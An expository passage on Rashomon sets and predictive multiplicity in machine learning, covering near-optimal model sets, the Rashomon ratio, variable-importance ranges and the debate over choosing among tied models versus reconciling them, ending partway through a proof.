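# Rashomon sets and the restriction of predictive models to a fixed hypothesis class

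## Hypothesis classes, loss and near-optimal models

A predictive model is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as the probability that a loan applicant will default, or a yes or no on whether a defendant will reoffend. In most prediction tasks, many models reach almost the same accuracy on the same data, and some of them disagree sharply about particular people. Researchers call the near-best models in a chosen family a Rashomon set, and the conflict among their predictions predictive multiplicity. Both depend on the family, because a model can count as near-best only if the analyst included it there. Analysts have good reasons to restrict the family.

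### Loss and the Brier score

A learning algorithm, or learner, compares models using a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given the outcome. For yes/no predictions, the usual loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and its average is the error rate. For predicted probabilities, a common loss is (q − y)², the squared difference between the prediction q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Its average over all cases is the Brier score, which is better when lower.

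The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they believed. Brier's original version adds up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale of the form above. Squared error rewards honesty for a reason that takes one line of algebra. If the event has true probability p, the expected loss of predicting q is

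p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is noise, which no prediction can remove. The second is zero only when q equals p.

Suppose loan applicants are described by two yes/no features, a and b. These divide the applicants into four groups of equal size, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the answer for a written first. The true probabilities of default are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so the noise terms are 0.16, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.16, which average 0.205. No model that uses only a and b can have an expected Brier score below 0.205, and a model that predicts the true probability in every group achieves this score.

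In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the learner can compute only the average loss on a training set of n past cases, called the empirical risk or training loss. For a model f, Lₙ(f) denotes the training loss and L(f) denotes the true loss, which is the expected loss on a new case from the population.

### Why learners restrict the class

A model with the lowest training loss can still predict poorly on new data, a problem called overfitting. In the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give the example of a learner who must predict from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty, when half of all papayas are. A model that predicts the recorded label for every papaya in the training set and "not tasty" for any other has zero training error but a true error of one half. The common remedy is to fix a set of permitted models, called the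 hypothesis class, before looking at the data and to search only within it. Examples include the set of all decision trees of depth at most three and the set of all linear functions of the features.

Some prior commitment of this kind is unavoidable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a "no free lunch" theorem for yes/no prediction. For any learner whose training set has fewer cases than half the number of possible inputs, there is a population on which some model makes no errors, yet the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a model that is wrong at least one time in eight. However, a restricted class may contain no very good model. The lowest true loss in the class is its approximation error, and the additional loss from choosing a model on a finite sample is the estimation error. Enlarging the class can reduce the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error.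 *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes the same trade-off in practice, where noisy outcomes make models do worse on test data and the analyst responds by choosing a simpler class.

A second reason is the time the search takes. Trying every model takes time proportional to the size of the class, and the class of all programs up to a given length doubles with each added bit. Smaller classes are not always easier to search, though. Consider rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn this class if it must return a rule of that form, even when one such rule fits the data perfectly. But every such rule can be rewritten as a single long list of conditions, each a three-way "or", and the larger class of all such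 lists is easy to search. A learner that searches the larger class may return a model outside the original one. This is called improper learning, whereas proper learning must return a member of the original class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David see nothing wrong with improper learning, since people usually want good predictions.

The third reason for restriction is that people sometimes want more than predictions. A judge or a loan officer, for example, may need to read the model. Rudin's standard of simplicity is a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a small optimised decision tree or a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. More data weakens the first reason and faster computers weaken the second, but neither affects the third.

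In the loan example, suppose each model in the class splits applicants on either a or b, with one prediction for those who answer no and another for those who answer yes. Under the Brier score, the best prediction for any group is its average probability of default, so the best split on a predicts (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35 for applicants who answer no and (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65 for those who answer yes. The best split on b gives the same two predictions.

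| Group | True probability | Split on a | Split on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Each model's prediction differs from the true probability by 0.15 in every group. That adds 0.15² = 0.0225 to the noise of 0.205, so both models have a Brier score of 0.2275. Any other pair of predictions on either split does worse, so these two models tie for best in the class. For comparison, predicting 0.5 for everybody scores 0.25.

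### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named the "Rashomon Effect" in the essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same crime. Breiman defined the effect relative to a class, as the existence of many different descriptions "in a class of functions giving about the same minimum error rate". The simplest case is a linear regression that may use only five of thirty available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually come within 1 percent of the best fit. The three equations Breiman gave as an illustration use fourteen different variables, and only one variable appears twice, so an analyst would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network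 100 times on the same data from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Later authors turned the effect into a set. Fix a class F, a loss, and a tolerance θ of zero or more. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the empirical Rashomon set as every model in the class whose training loss is within θ of the lowest:

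Rₙ(θ) = { f in F : Lₙ(f) ≤ min Lₙ + θ }.

The minimum runs over F. The true Rashomon set, which Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, define beside the empirical one, has the true loss in place of the training loss:

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ min L + θ }.

An analyst can compute only the empirical set Rₙ(θ) but cares about the true set R(θ). How much the two differ depends on the class. Suppose the training loss of every model in F is within some margin η of its true loss. Then every member of Rₙ(θ) belongs to R(θ + 2η), and every member of R(θ) belongs to Rₙ(θ + 2η). The margin is doubled because the two losses can differ by η both for the model and for the best model it is compared with. For a finite class and a bounded loss, enough data make η as small as one likes. With no restriction on the class, the empirical set is no longer a guide to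 the true one. It would include any function that fits the training cases as well as possible, whatever that function predicted elsewhere, so its members would between them make every conceivable prediction for every new applicant. A Rashomon set is therefore informative only if the class is restricted.

Authors define near-optimal models differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from the loss of a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses. Coupkova and Boutin also allow an "anchored" set, with a fixed ceiling on the loss. In *REALITrees* (2026), a paper on small decision trees, the tolerance is a percentage of the best loss instead of an amount added to it. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, add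 a penalty for complexity to the loss and describe the typical tolerance as a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3 percent.

Earlier work mostly restricted the hypothesis class to one type of model so that the Rashomon set could be computed or sampled. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) covers several types at once, each with its own range of settings, but the class is still limited to the models that the listed learning algorithms can return.

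Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, argue for a tolerance above zero because a model with slightly higher training error may perform better in deployment, so a small gap in training error is a poor reason to exclude it. They advise a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes the model that will perform best in deployment. Even in the small example, the tolerance changes which models are in the set. At a tolerance of zero, the true Rashomon set of the one-split class contains only the two models in the table. At 0.005 it also includes models that move one of the two predictions by up to 0.1. At 0.0225 it includes the model that predicts 0.5 for every applicant, using neither feature.

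### Conflicting predictions

Breiman worried mainly about explanations. Two models can rely on different variables and still make the same prediction for every person in the data, so choosing between them changes only the explanation. Marx and colleagues focused on models whose predictions differ. In their definition, a task shows predictive multiplicity when some model in the Rashomon set gives at least one person a different prediction from the baseline model, the one the institution would otherwise deploy. They proposed two measures of its severity, both relative to the baseline.

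Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the institution switched to a single competing model. Ambiguity is calculated by finding the worst competitor for each person and then averaging over people, while discrepancy is calculated by averaging over people for each competitor and then taking the worst competitor. Discrepancy can therefore never exceed ambiguity.

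Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ widely. Marx and colleagues construct 100 data points in four groups of 25, again from two yes/no features, where the outcome is positive when exactly one feature is "yes". No linear classifier can get all four groups right, but four different ones get three right, each failing on a different group. Any two of these classifiers disagree on exactly the two groups where one of them fails, so discrepancy is 50 percent. But for every group, one classifier fails and the other three do not, so every person's prediction depends on the choice of model, and ambiguity is 100 percent.

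Accuracy limits discrepancy. When two yes/no predictions conflict, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of conflicts cannot exceed the two models' combined number of errors. Discrepancy is therefore at most twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. With an error rate of 25 percent and a tolerance of zero, this upper bound is 50 percent, which is the discrepancy in the example.

Almost any two models that predict probabilities differ in some decimal place, so measuring their disagreement requires a threshold. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a prediction as changed only if it moves by at least a chosen amount. It also interprets ambiguity as the share of people an institution would turn away if it declined to predict for anyone whose estimates conflict.

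The two one-split models agree on groups 00 and 11, but their predictions differ by 0.3 on groups 01 and 10, which make up half the population. A lender who refuses anyone with a predicted risk above one half would refuse group 10 and accept group 01 under the split on a, and do the reverse under the split on b. With the split on a as baseline, a tolerance of zero and a threshold of 0.3, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 50 percent, since there is only one competitor. They differ as soon as the tolerance rises. At a tolerance of 0.005 and a threshold of 0.1, every applicant's prediction is changed by some competitor, so ambiguity is 100 percent, but no single competitor changes the predictions for more than three of the four groups, so discrepancy is 75 percent.

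More data on these applicants would not show which split is better, because the two models tie in true loss, not just on one sample. An analyst can keep the class and choose between the models for another reason, such as b being easier to verify than a. Or the analyst can treat the gap of 0.3 as proof that at least one model is wrong about half the applicants, and correct the models for those applicants, even if the result no longer splits on one feature.

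## The case for keeping the class and choosing among its good models

Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova, Aaron Fisher and their co-authors argue that a tie between two models in a class doesn't remove the analyst's reasons for restricting the choice to that class. They recommend finding all the near-best models in the class, seeing where they differ, and choosing among them by criteria that the loss doesn't measure. For example, an analyst with two tied one-split models can keep the class and pick the split on b because a loan officer can check b more easily.

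Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate the starting point with loan-applicant data from the American credit-scoring company FICO. They compared seven kinds of model that predict default from 23 facts about each applicant's credit history. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7 to 73.8 percent, and each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples. The table shows four of the seven. Its last three columns give the factor by which a model's loss grows when the analyst shuffles one variable's values among the applicants. A factor of 1.18 means 18 percent more loss, and 1.00 means no change.

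| Model | Test accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (a sum of many small trees) | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine (a curved boundary between outcomes) | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model (small scores combined into one) | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

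Revolving balances are the most important variable in the logistic regression but have no importance in the additive model. An analyst who fitted only one of these models would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about that variable.

Learning theory gives no reason to prefer one member of the Rashomon set to another of equal complexity if new cases come from the same population as the training data. Rudin and colleagues accept this but think the condition rarely holds. Real data contain mistakes, and users know things that the data do not record. A loan officer may look at the first tree an algorithm returns and notice that predicted risk falls as missed payments rise. The analyst then has to reformulate the optimisation problem to address this, solve it again, and repeat the process for each new objection. Rudin and colleagues call this the "interaction bottleneck". They propose computing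 all the good models once and letting the user search them.

### Computing the set

For linear models with squared error, the set has an exact shape. Let X be the matrix of features with one row per case, Y the list of outcomes and ω the model's p coefficients. Ridge regression minimises

(Xω − Y)ᵀ(Xω − Y) + Cωᵀω,

where C sets a penalty on large coefficients and C = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), show that if ω̂ is the minimiser, any other ω has a loss that is higher by exactly

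(ω − ω̂)ᵀ(XᵀX + CI)(ω − ω̂),

where I is the identity matrix. The Rashomon set contains every ω for which this quantity is at most the tolerance θ. That is an ellipsoid centred on ω̂, with half-axes of length √(θ/(σᵢ² + C)). The σᵢ are the singular values of X, which measure how much the cases vary in each direction. Where they vary little, the ellipsoid is long. Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.98 and no penalty. The ellipsoid is then about ten times as long in the direction where one coefficient rises and the other falls as in the direction where both rise together, so an analyst can move weight from one feature to the other at almost no cost in accuracy. The outcomes Y determine where the centre lies but have no effect on the ellipsoid's size or shape.

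Decision trees have no such formula. A tree applies a sequence of yes/no tests and makes a prediction at each end point, or leaf. With ten yes/no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth at most four, too many to check one by one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm that can nevertheless list every good one. A tree's score is its share of errors on the training set plus a penalty λ for each leaf. TreeFARMS takes the lowest possible score, found by an earlier algorithm, raises it by a chosen percentage to set a threshold, and searches for every tree that scores no higher than that threshold.

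The search works with unfinished trees, in which some leaves are final and others may still split. The share of cases misclassified in the final leaves, plus the penalty for all current leaves, is a lower bound on the score of any tree grown from the unfinished one, because further splits add leaves and cannot undo those errors. If the bound exceeds the ceiling, TreeFARMS discards the unfinished tree and all its descendants. Suppose there are 100 cases, the penalty λ is 0.01 per leaf and the ceiling is 0.22. An unfinished tree with three leaves and 15 errors in the final ones has a bound of 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18, so TreeFARMS keeps it.

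A second bound rules out more trees. When cases have identical features but different outcomes, every tree must misclassify the minority among them. If the leaves that may still split contain five such unavoidable errors, the bound rises to 0.23 and the search stops. With four, the bound is exactly 0.22. The tree itself may still qualify, but any further split would add at least 0.01, so TreeFARMS does not explore its descendants. Likewise, if the lower bounds for the two sides of a split add up to more than the ceiling, no good tree contains that split. Xin and colleagues also had to switch off two of the earlier algorithm's shortcuts, which speed up the search for the best tree but can discard trees that are nearly as good.

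With n cases there are only about n possible error counts, so huge numbers of trees share the same score. To save space, TreeFARMS stores each group of cases once for each score and records which pairs of smaller groups produce it, instead of writing out every tree. It can also count the trees or draw one at random without listing them all, which helps because the set can be enormous. On COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, the set contained 10¹² trees with a penalty of 0.005 and a ceiling 15 percent above the best score.

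Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with earlier ways an analyst might have tried to collect most of the good trees, such as refitting trees on random parts of the data. On the Monk2 benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampler found 488 distinct trees, and the refitting methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not in the Rashomon set.

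The analyst can also use the full list to answer questions that did not come up at the start. If one outcome is rare, for example, the analyst may care about balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight. Xin and colleagues prove that a large enough set for ordinary accuracy contains the whole set for balanced accuracy, so the analyst can filter the existing set instead of searching again. They also prove that if someone removes K of the n cases, the new best tree is still in the old set, provided that the tolerance, as a fraction of the best score, was at least 2K/(n × best score). With 1,000 cases and a best score of 0.25, a tolerance of 8 percent covers the removal of any ten cases.

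Similar algorithms exist for sparse generalised additive models and for scoring systems, in which the user adds up a few whole-number points. For neural networks, analysts can only sample good models, either by training again from new random starting points, as Breiman did, or by using dropout, which switches off random units of a trained network to produce variants. The Monk2 result is a reason to treat such samples with caution, because they can prove that good models disagree but not that they agree.

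### The Rashomon ratio and the existence of simple models

Raw counts of good models are hard to compare across classes of different sizes. Semenova and colleagues therefore define the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of the hypothesis class that lies in the Rashomon set. In a finite class, this is the number of models in the set divided by the number in the class. A continuous class requires volumes instead of counts, so the ratio depends on how the analyst measures volume.

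In the loan example, at a tolerance of 0.005, a model that splits on a is in the true Rashomon set if its two predictions lie within a circle of radius 0.1 around the best pair, 0.35 and 0.65. The circle has an area of about 0.031, and all possible pairs of predictions fill a square of area 1. The same holds for models that split on b, so the Rashomon ratio is 3.1 percent. Enlarging the class to allow a separate prediction for each of the four groups lowers the ratio to about 0.2 percent at the same tolerance.

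Semenova and colleagues use the ratio to argue that a simple, accurate model probably exists before anyone has looked for it. Finding an optimal simple model is usually a hard computational problem, and an analyst who expects to fail will not try. Their argument has two parts. The first concerns what a simple model in the set would be worth. Let F₁ be a simple class inside a complex class F₂, both finite, with a loss between 0 and B. Let L* be the lowest true loss in F₂, and suppose that at least one simple model has a true loss within θ of it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the lowest training loss in the simple class lies between

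L* − B√(log(2|F₁|/δ)/(2n)) and L* + θ + B√(log(1/δ)/(2n)),

where |F₁| is the number of simple models. The analyst does not need to know which simple model is the good one. Searching the simple class costs at most θ plus a sampling error that shrinks as n grows.

The second part concerns when the complex class's Rashomon set will contain a simple model. If the simple models were a random draw from the complex class, the chance that all of them miss the set would shrink quickly as their number grew. With 100,000 simple models, a Rashomon ratio of 0.0053 percent gives a 99 percent chance that the guarantee holds. Semenova and colleagues call this case artificial and offer a more realistic one, in which small changes to a model change its loss only slightly and every good complex model has a simple model within a certain distance. Any ball of that radius inside the Rashomon set then contains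 a simple model. A larger set has room for more non-overlapping balls, each with its own simple model.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple neighbour. Applied to the best complex model, this assumption already implies that some simple model is almost as good, whatever the size of the set. A large set adds more simple models to choose from. But the assumption can fail, as in the loan example, where the best model with four separate predictions scores 0.205 and the best one-split models score 0.2275, so at a tolerance of 0.005 the larger class's set contains no one-split model. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for tables of recorded facts on the grounds that any boosted set of trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, which a shallow tree can often approximate. On the FICO data, a tree with seven leaves reached about 72 percent accuracy,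 and an additive model with 11 features reached 72.3 percent, the same as boosted trees. An optimiser found each of the two simple models in under ten seconds. The competition's organisers had assumed that no readable model could do so well.

Semenova and colleagues ran logistic regression, single trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 datasets. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven per data split, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Wherever the ratio was relatively large, all five algorithms came within about five points of one another, and their accuracy generalized to test data. Where the ratio was tiny, the algorithms performed similarly on some datasets and differed widely on others. A large ratio may therefore explain why several methods perform alike, but it is not the only possible explanation.

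This experiment supports only limited conclusions. The "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁷ percent, so the random-draw calculation would need some 10³⁹ simple models and cannot explain the result. Five points of accuracy can also matter a lot to a lender. The FICO comparison, where readable models matched the others to within a point or two, is better evidence that simplicity need not reduce accuracy, although it is only one dataset.

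### From noisy outcomes to larger ratios

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that good models are so plentiful in lending, medicine and criminal justice because nobody could predict the outcomes perfectly. Whether a released prisoner reoffends within two years, for example, depends partly on events that have not yet happened, such as finding a job. Their explanation has four steps.

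First, noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10 percent and each recorded outcome then flips with probability 0.2. The error rate rises to 26 percent, and the variance of the 0-or-1 loss from 0.09 to about 0.19. Second, higher variance makes training results less reliable. For every model in a finite true Rashomon set of M members, with probability at least 1 − δ,

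L(f) − Lₙ(f) ≤ (2/(3n)) log(M/δ) + √((2σ²/n) log(M/δ)),

where σ² is the largest variance of the loss in the set. More noise raises σ² and so allows a wider gap between training and true loss. Third, the analyst notices the gap on held-out data and moves to a simpler class. Fourth, good models make up a larger share of the simpler class, as in the loan example.

The second step proves only that the gap may be wider, because the formula is an upper limit. Experiments supply some of the missing evidence. Semenova, Chen and colleagues added label noise to four datasets and used cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out parts of the data, to choose the depth of a tree. The chosen depth fell as noise rose. For the fourth step, they proved that the ratio is larger for shallower trees under two main conditions: every leaf of every good tree must be right clearly more often than wrong,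 and there must be enough features so weak that no tree built only from them is good. They also computed the ratio for trees of depth one to seven on 14 datasets, and a related ratio, which counts distinct patterns of predictions, for linear models with one to four features on six datasets. Both ratios fell as the class grew more complex.

Noise in the outcomes can also enlarge the Rashomon set when the class stays fixed. If every outcome flips with the same probability ρ, the difference between two models' expected error rates is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.2, a gap of five percentage points becomes three, so a tolerance of three points now admits a model that it used to exclude. When Semenova, Chen and colleagues flipped more outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of trees of depth four in the set rose on average.

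The 2022 paper also found large ratios on clean datasets, such as one on voting in the US Congress. When the two outcomes lie far apart in the data, almost any sensible boundary separates them. In numerical checks with a single feature that follows a bell curve of standard deviation 1 within each outcome, the set of good cut-off points was smallest when the two averages were about 2 apart, and grew as they moved closer together or further apart. But when outcomes follow a complicated rule without noise, there can be very few good models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues say that the link from noise to larger sets rests mostly on experiments and that they have studied few loss functions. An analyst with noisy data therefore has good reason to look for a simple model, but may not find one.

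### Importance as a range over the set

Even an analyst who never deploys a model may want to know which variables matter. Fisher and colleagues define model reliance on a variable as a model's expected loss when that variable's value comes from another randomly chosen person, divided by the model's ordinary expected loss. The last three columns of the FICO table show this ratio. They define model class reliance as the lowest and highest model reliance over the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on the variable. If the highest is close to 1, the analyst can drop the variable with little increase in loss.

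In the loan example, the split on a has a Brier score of 0.2275. Replacing each applicant's answer to a with someone else's worsens the score to 0.2725, so model reliance on a is about 1.20. The split on b ignores a, so its reliance on a is 1. At a tolerance of zero, model class reliance on a therefore ranges from 1 to about 1.20, and by symmetry so does model class reliance on b. Comparing the two models shows that a good model can use either variable and ignore the other, which examining only one of them would not show.

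Fisher and colleagues show how to compute the range of model reliance for linear models and for a flexible family called kernel regression, and they prove bounds on how far the range in a sample can be from the true range. For small trees, TreeFARMS lists every good tree, so an analyst can calculate model reliance for each one and find the exact range in the data. In survey data on who would accept a coupon for a bar, Xin and colleagues found that two variables recording how often people go to bars had the highest model reliance at both ends of the range, and that every good tree relied on them.

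The best-known application concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US courts use and whose formula is secret. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much the score depended on race and sex. Using criminal records from Broward County, Florida, they fitted models to predict the score itself rather than reoffending, then calculated the least and the most that any model that predicted it well relied on these variables. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score, though it could still depend on race. Their conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

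Correlated variables make the range wide. If age and wealth carry much the same information, some good models will use one and some the other. This variation may not interest the analyst, so Fisher and colleagues propose a second measure, which swaps a variable's values only between people who match on every other variable. It isolates the information that only this variable provides, but it is harder to estimate because exact matches are rare when there are many variables.

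### Choosing a member or reporting the range

Rudin and colleagues advise analysts to start with complex models to learn what accuracy is achievable, then try to match it using a modern algorithm that produces readable models. If users find a flaw in the resulting model, they should explore the Rashomon set for one without it. Some requirements are easy to state, for instance that predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise, and a computer can check every model in the set against them. People discover other preferences only when they see the alternatives. The interactive tool TimberTrek displays 1,365 good trees for the COMPAS data and lets users browse them by structure and by the variables each tree uses. Analysts can also consider fairness when choosing among the models.

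When no preference singles out one model, the analyst can report the range of the good models' predictions, such as 0.35 to 0.65 for an applicant in group 10. The lender then knows that the decision depends on the choice of model.

Rudin restated the case in April 2026, in a keynote at a conference of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), Rudin said the standard framework is flawed because its algorithms return one model when they could return all the sufficiently good ones. One example was an early project to decide which manholes in New York City's power grid needed repair. Engineers could not make sense of the recommendations from complex models, and when the team switched to readable ones, accuracy improved because people could spot the mistakes. Another example was a system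 that predicts breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. Rudin's team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and used that signal to build a much simpler model that performed nearly as well. Whether the small loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the use.

Rudin and colleagues prefer readable models, but they would accept a complex model if it were always right or if nobody needed a reason for its output, as when tracing the outline of an organ in a scan. They would also accept a complex model if there were no practical way to build a readable one.

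### Who sets the tolerance?

Everything above depends on a number the analyst picks. The experiment on 38 datasets used five percentage points, while the work on TreeFARMS used 5, 10 or 15 percent of the best score. This choice can affect whether good models disagree about an applicant.

The choice of reference model matters less. Fisher and colleagues fix it in advance to simplify the theory, and any reference within the class gives a set at least as large as the one around the best model. A poor reference can therefore admit extra models but never exclude one that belongs in the set. TreeFARMS avoids the issue by finding the best tree first.

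One way to address the choice of tolerance is to repeat the analysis at many values. Fisher and colleagues' method produces limits on model class reliance for every tolerance at once. In the loan example, raising the tolerance from zero to 0.005 moves the upper end of the range for a from 1.20 to about 1.28, while the lower end stays at 1. The tolerance therefore affects how much a good model can rely on a, but not the finding that a good model can do without it.

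An analyst can also set the tolerance from a rough estimate of how many records are unreliable. Hsu and colleagues prove that if two datasets of n cases differ in at most K of them, every model in the Rashomon set of one belongs to the set of the other once the tolerance rises by 2K/n. A tolerance of two percentage points therefore includes every model that could have come out best if up to 1 percent of the records had been different. The estimate is easier to discuss than the tolerance itself, but the choice still requires judgement, because how much accuracy to give up for a readable model depends on the consequences of errors.

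### Benefits and harms of a large set

Hsu and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that a large set of good models can make an institution both safer and more exposed. They start with a single sparse model, which reveals little about its training data because the information in a tree grows only in proportion to its number of leaves and slowly with the number of features. But such a model is vulnerable to altered inputs. For a short list of if-then rules that each test one condition, changing a single feature per case can be enough to cause many errors, unless one outcome is much more common than the other.

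If a model is attacked, an institution with a large Rashomon set can switch to another good model without retraining. This helps only if the replacement makes different predictions on the altered cases. The two models' error rates on those cases can differ by no more than the share on which their predictions differ, so a near-copy of the attacked model does almost as badly. Hsu and colleagues confirmed this pattern with TreeFARMS. They built attacks on the best tree and tested them on the rest of the set, and the trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's kept the highest accuracy.

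The set is also fairly stable under small changes to the data. When Hsu and colleagues changed 6 percent of the records in a dataset and raised the tolerance as their theorem requires, more than 80 percent of the good models remained. With 2 percent changed, the old and new sets were nearly identical. An analyst can therefore keep using the same list after small corrections to the data.

The harm comes from publishing the models, because each one gives an outsider more information about the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on samples of 100 cases, then gave as many as 200 trees to a program that reconstructs their training data. The reconstruction became more accurate as they released more trees, especially when they picked trees that disagreed with one another. Small neural networks showed the same trade-off between resistance to attack and leakage. A bank would typically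 have far more than 100 cases, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in practice.

One recommendation is for an institution to keep a varied set of good models internally and publish only a few of them. The analyst can still choose freely among the models, but outsiders are less able to check that choice, because showing an applicant or regulator every good alternative would be the most revealing release. Both the protection against attacks and the extra information revealed by releasing more models depend on the models disagreeing. If they all gave the same prediction for every possible input, switching between them would not protect against an attack, and releasing a second one would give an outsider no new information.

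## The case for correcting models until they agree, even outside the class

The two tied one-split models lead a lender to opposite decisions about an applicant from group 10. The lender may find one model easier to check, but that has no bearing on whether this applicant will default. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that the lender should correct the models until they agree instead of choosing between them. When two models disagree about many people, the analyst can use past outcomes to identify a group that at least one model gets wrong, and then correct that model. The corrected model may fall outside the hypothesis class, and Roth and his co-authors regard this freedom as the key to the method.

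### The reference class problem

The argument begins with individual probabilities, which are the probabilities of one-time events, such as Alice's death within the next 12 months. Nobody can measure this probability, because Alice will either die in that period or not. An insurer can only measure the death rate in a large group of people who resemble her, which philosophers call a reference class. But Alice belongs to many such groups, and their death rates can differ. The insurer might match people on age, sex and blood pressure, or also on weight, job and vaccination history. Matching on everything known about Alice would leave too few people to measure a death rate. The data do not determine which group to use, and this is called the reference class problem.

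The loan example contains a small version of it. The default rate is 0.65 among applicants who answer yes to a, and 0.35 among applicants who answer no to b. An applicant in group 10 belongs to both classes, and each model uses one of them. With two yes/no features, the lender could measure the default rate in group 10 directly. With 23 facts about each applicant, as in the FICO data, there may be no other applicant who matches on all 23.

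A bad choice of reference class can also be unjust. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell an incident from the memoirs of the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman at the club handed him a coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so race alone suggested that Franklin was an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms, so a reference class based on clothing would have given the right answer.

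Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem gets easier when a model makes thousands of predictions, even though each one depends on a debatable choice of class. They accept that data cannot settle a dispute about Alice alone. But if two models disagree about thousands of people, an analyst can measure outcomes across that group. Two models may match the observed averages in every reference class anyone has thought to check and still disagree widely. The people they disagree about then form a further class to check, and at least one of the models will fail to match the observed average there.

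### How a disagreement falsifies a model

Let f₁ and f₂ be the two models, and let ε be the largest difference between their predictions that the analyst will ignore. (This ε is different from the tolerance that defines a Rashomon set.) The disagreement region is the set of cases on which the predictions differ by more than ε.

A model that gave everyone's true probability would match the average outcome in every group, apart from chance variation. If a model's average prediction in a large group is far from the observed rate, the analyst can therefore reject the claim that the model gives true probabilities. This is statistical falsification, not logical proof. For example, about 50 of 100 applicants from group 10 will default, with a standard error of five percentage points, so the prediction of 0.65 is three standard errors too high.

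Checking the models over the whole disagreement region can miss their errors, because errors in different parts of the region can cancel. In the loan example, the region consists of groups 01 and 10. The split on a predicts 0.35 for one group and 0.65 for the other, and the split on b predicts the reverse. Both models average 0.5 over the region, which matches the observed default rate, so both pass.

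Roth and colleagues avoid this by splitting the region according to which model's prediction is higher. In group 10, the model that splits on a predicts 0.65 and the other predicts 0.35. The observed rate cannot equal both numbers, so at least one model must be wrong. The rate is 0.5, so both are wrong by 0.15. The same happens in group 01 with the models' roles reversed.

The general result is a lemma about the size of the failure. Suppose the disagreement region contains a share α of the population. Then on at least one of its two parts, for at least one of the two models,

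(share of the population in the part) × (average outcome − average prediction)² ≥ αε²/8.

The proof takes four steps.

1. The two parts together make up the region, so at least one of them contains a share of α/2 or more.
2. On that part, the same model is higher in every case, by more than ε. The models' average predictions on that part therefore differ by more than ε.
3. The average outcome cannot be closer than ε/2 to both average predictions. At least one model's average is therefore wrong by ε/2 or more.
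4. Multiplying the share by the squared error gives at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

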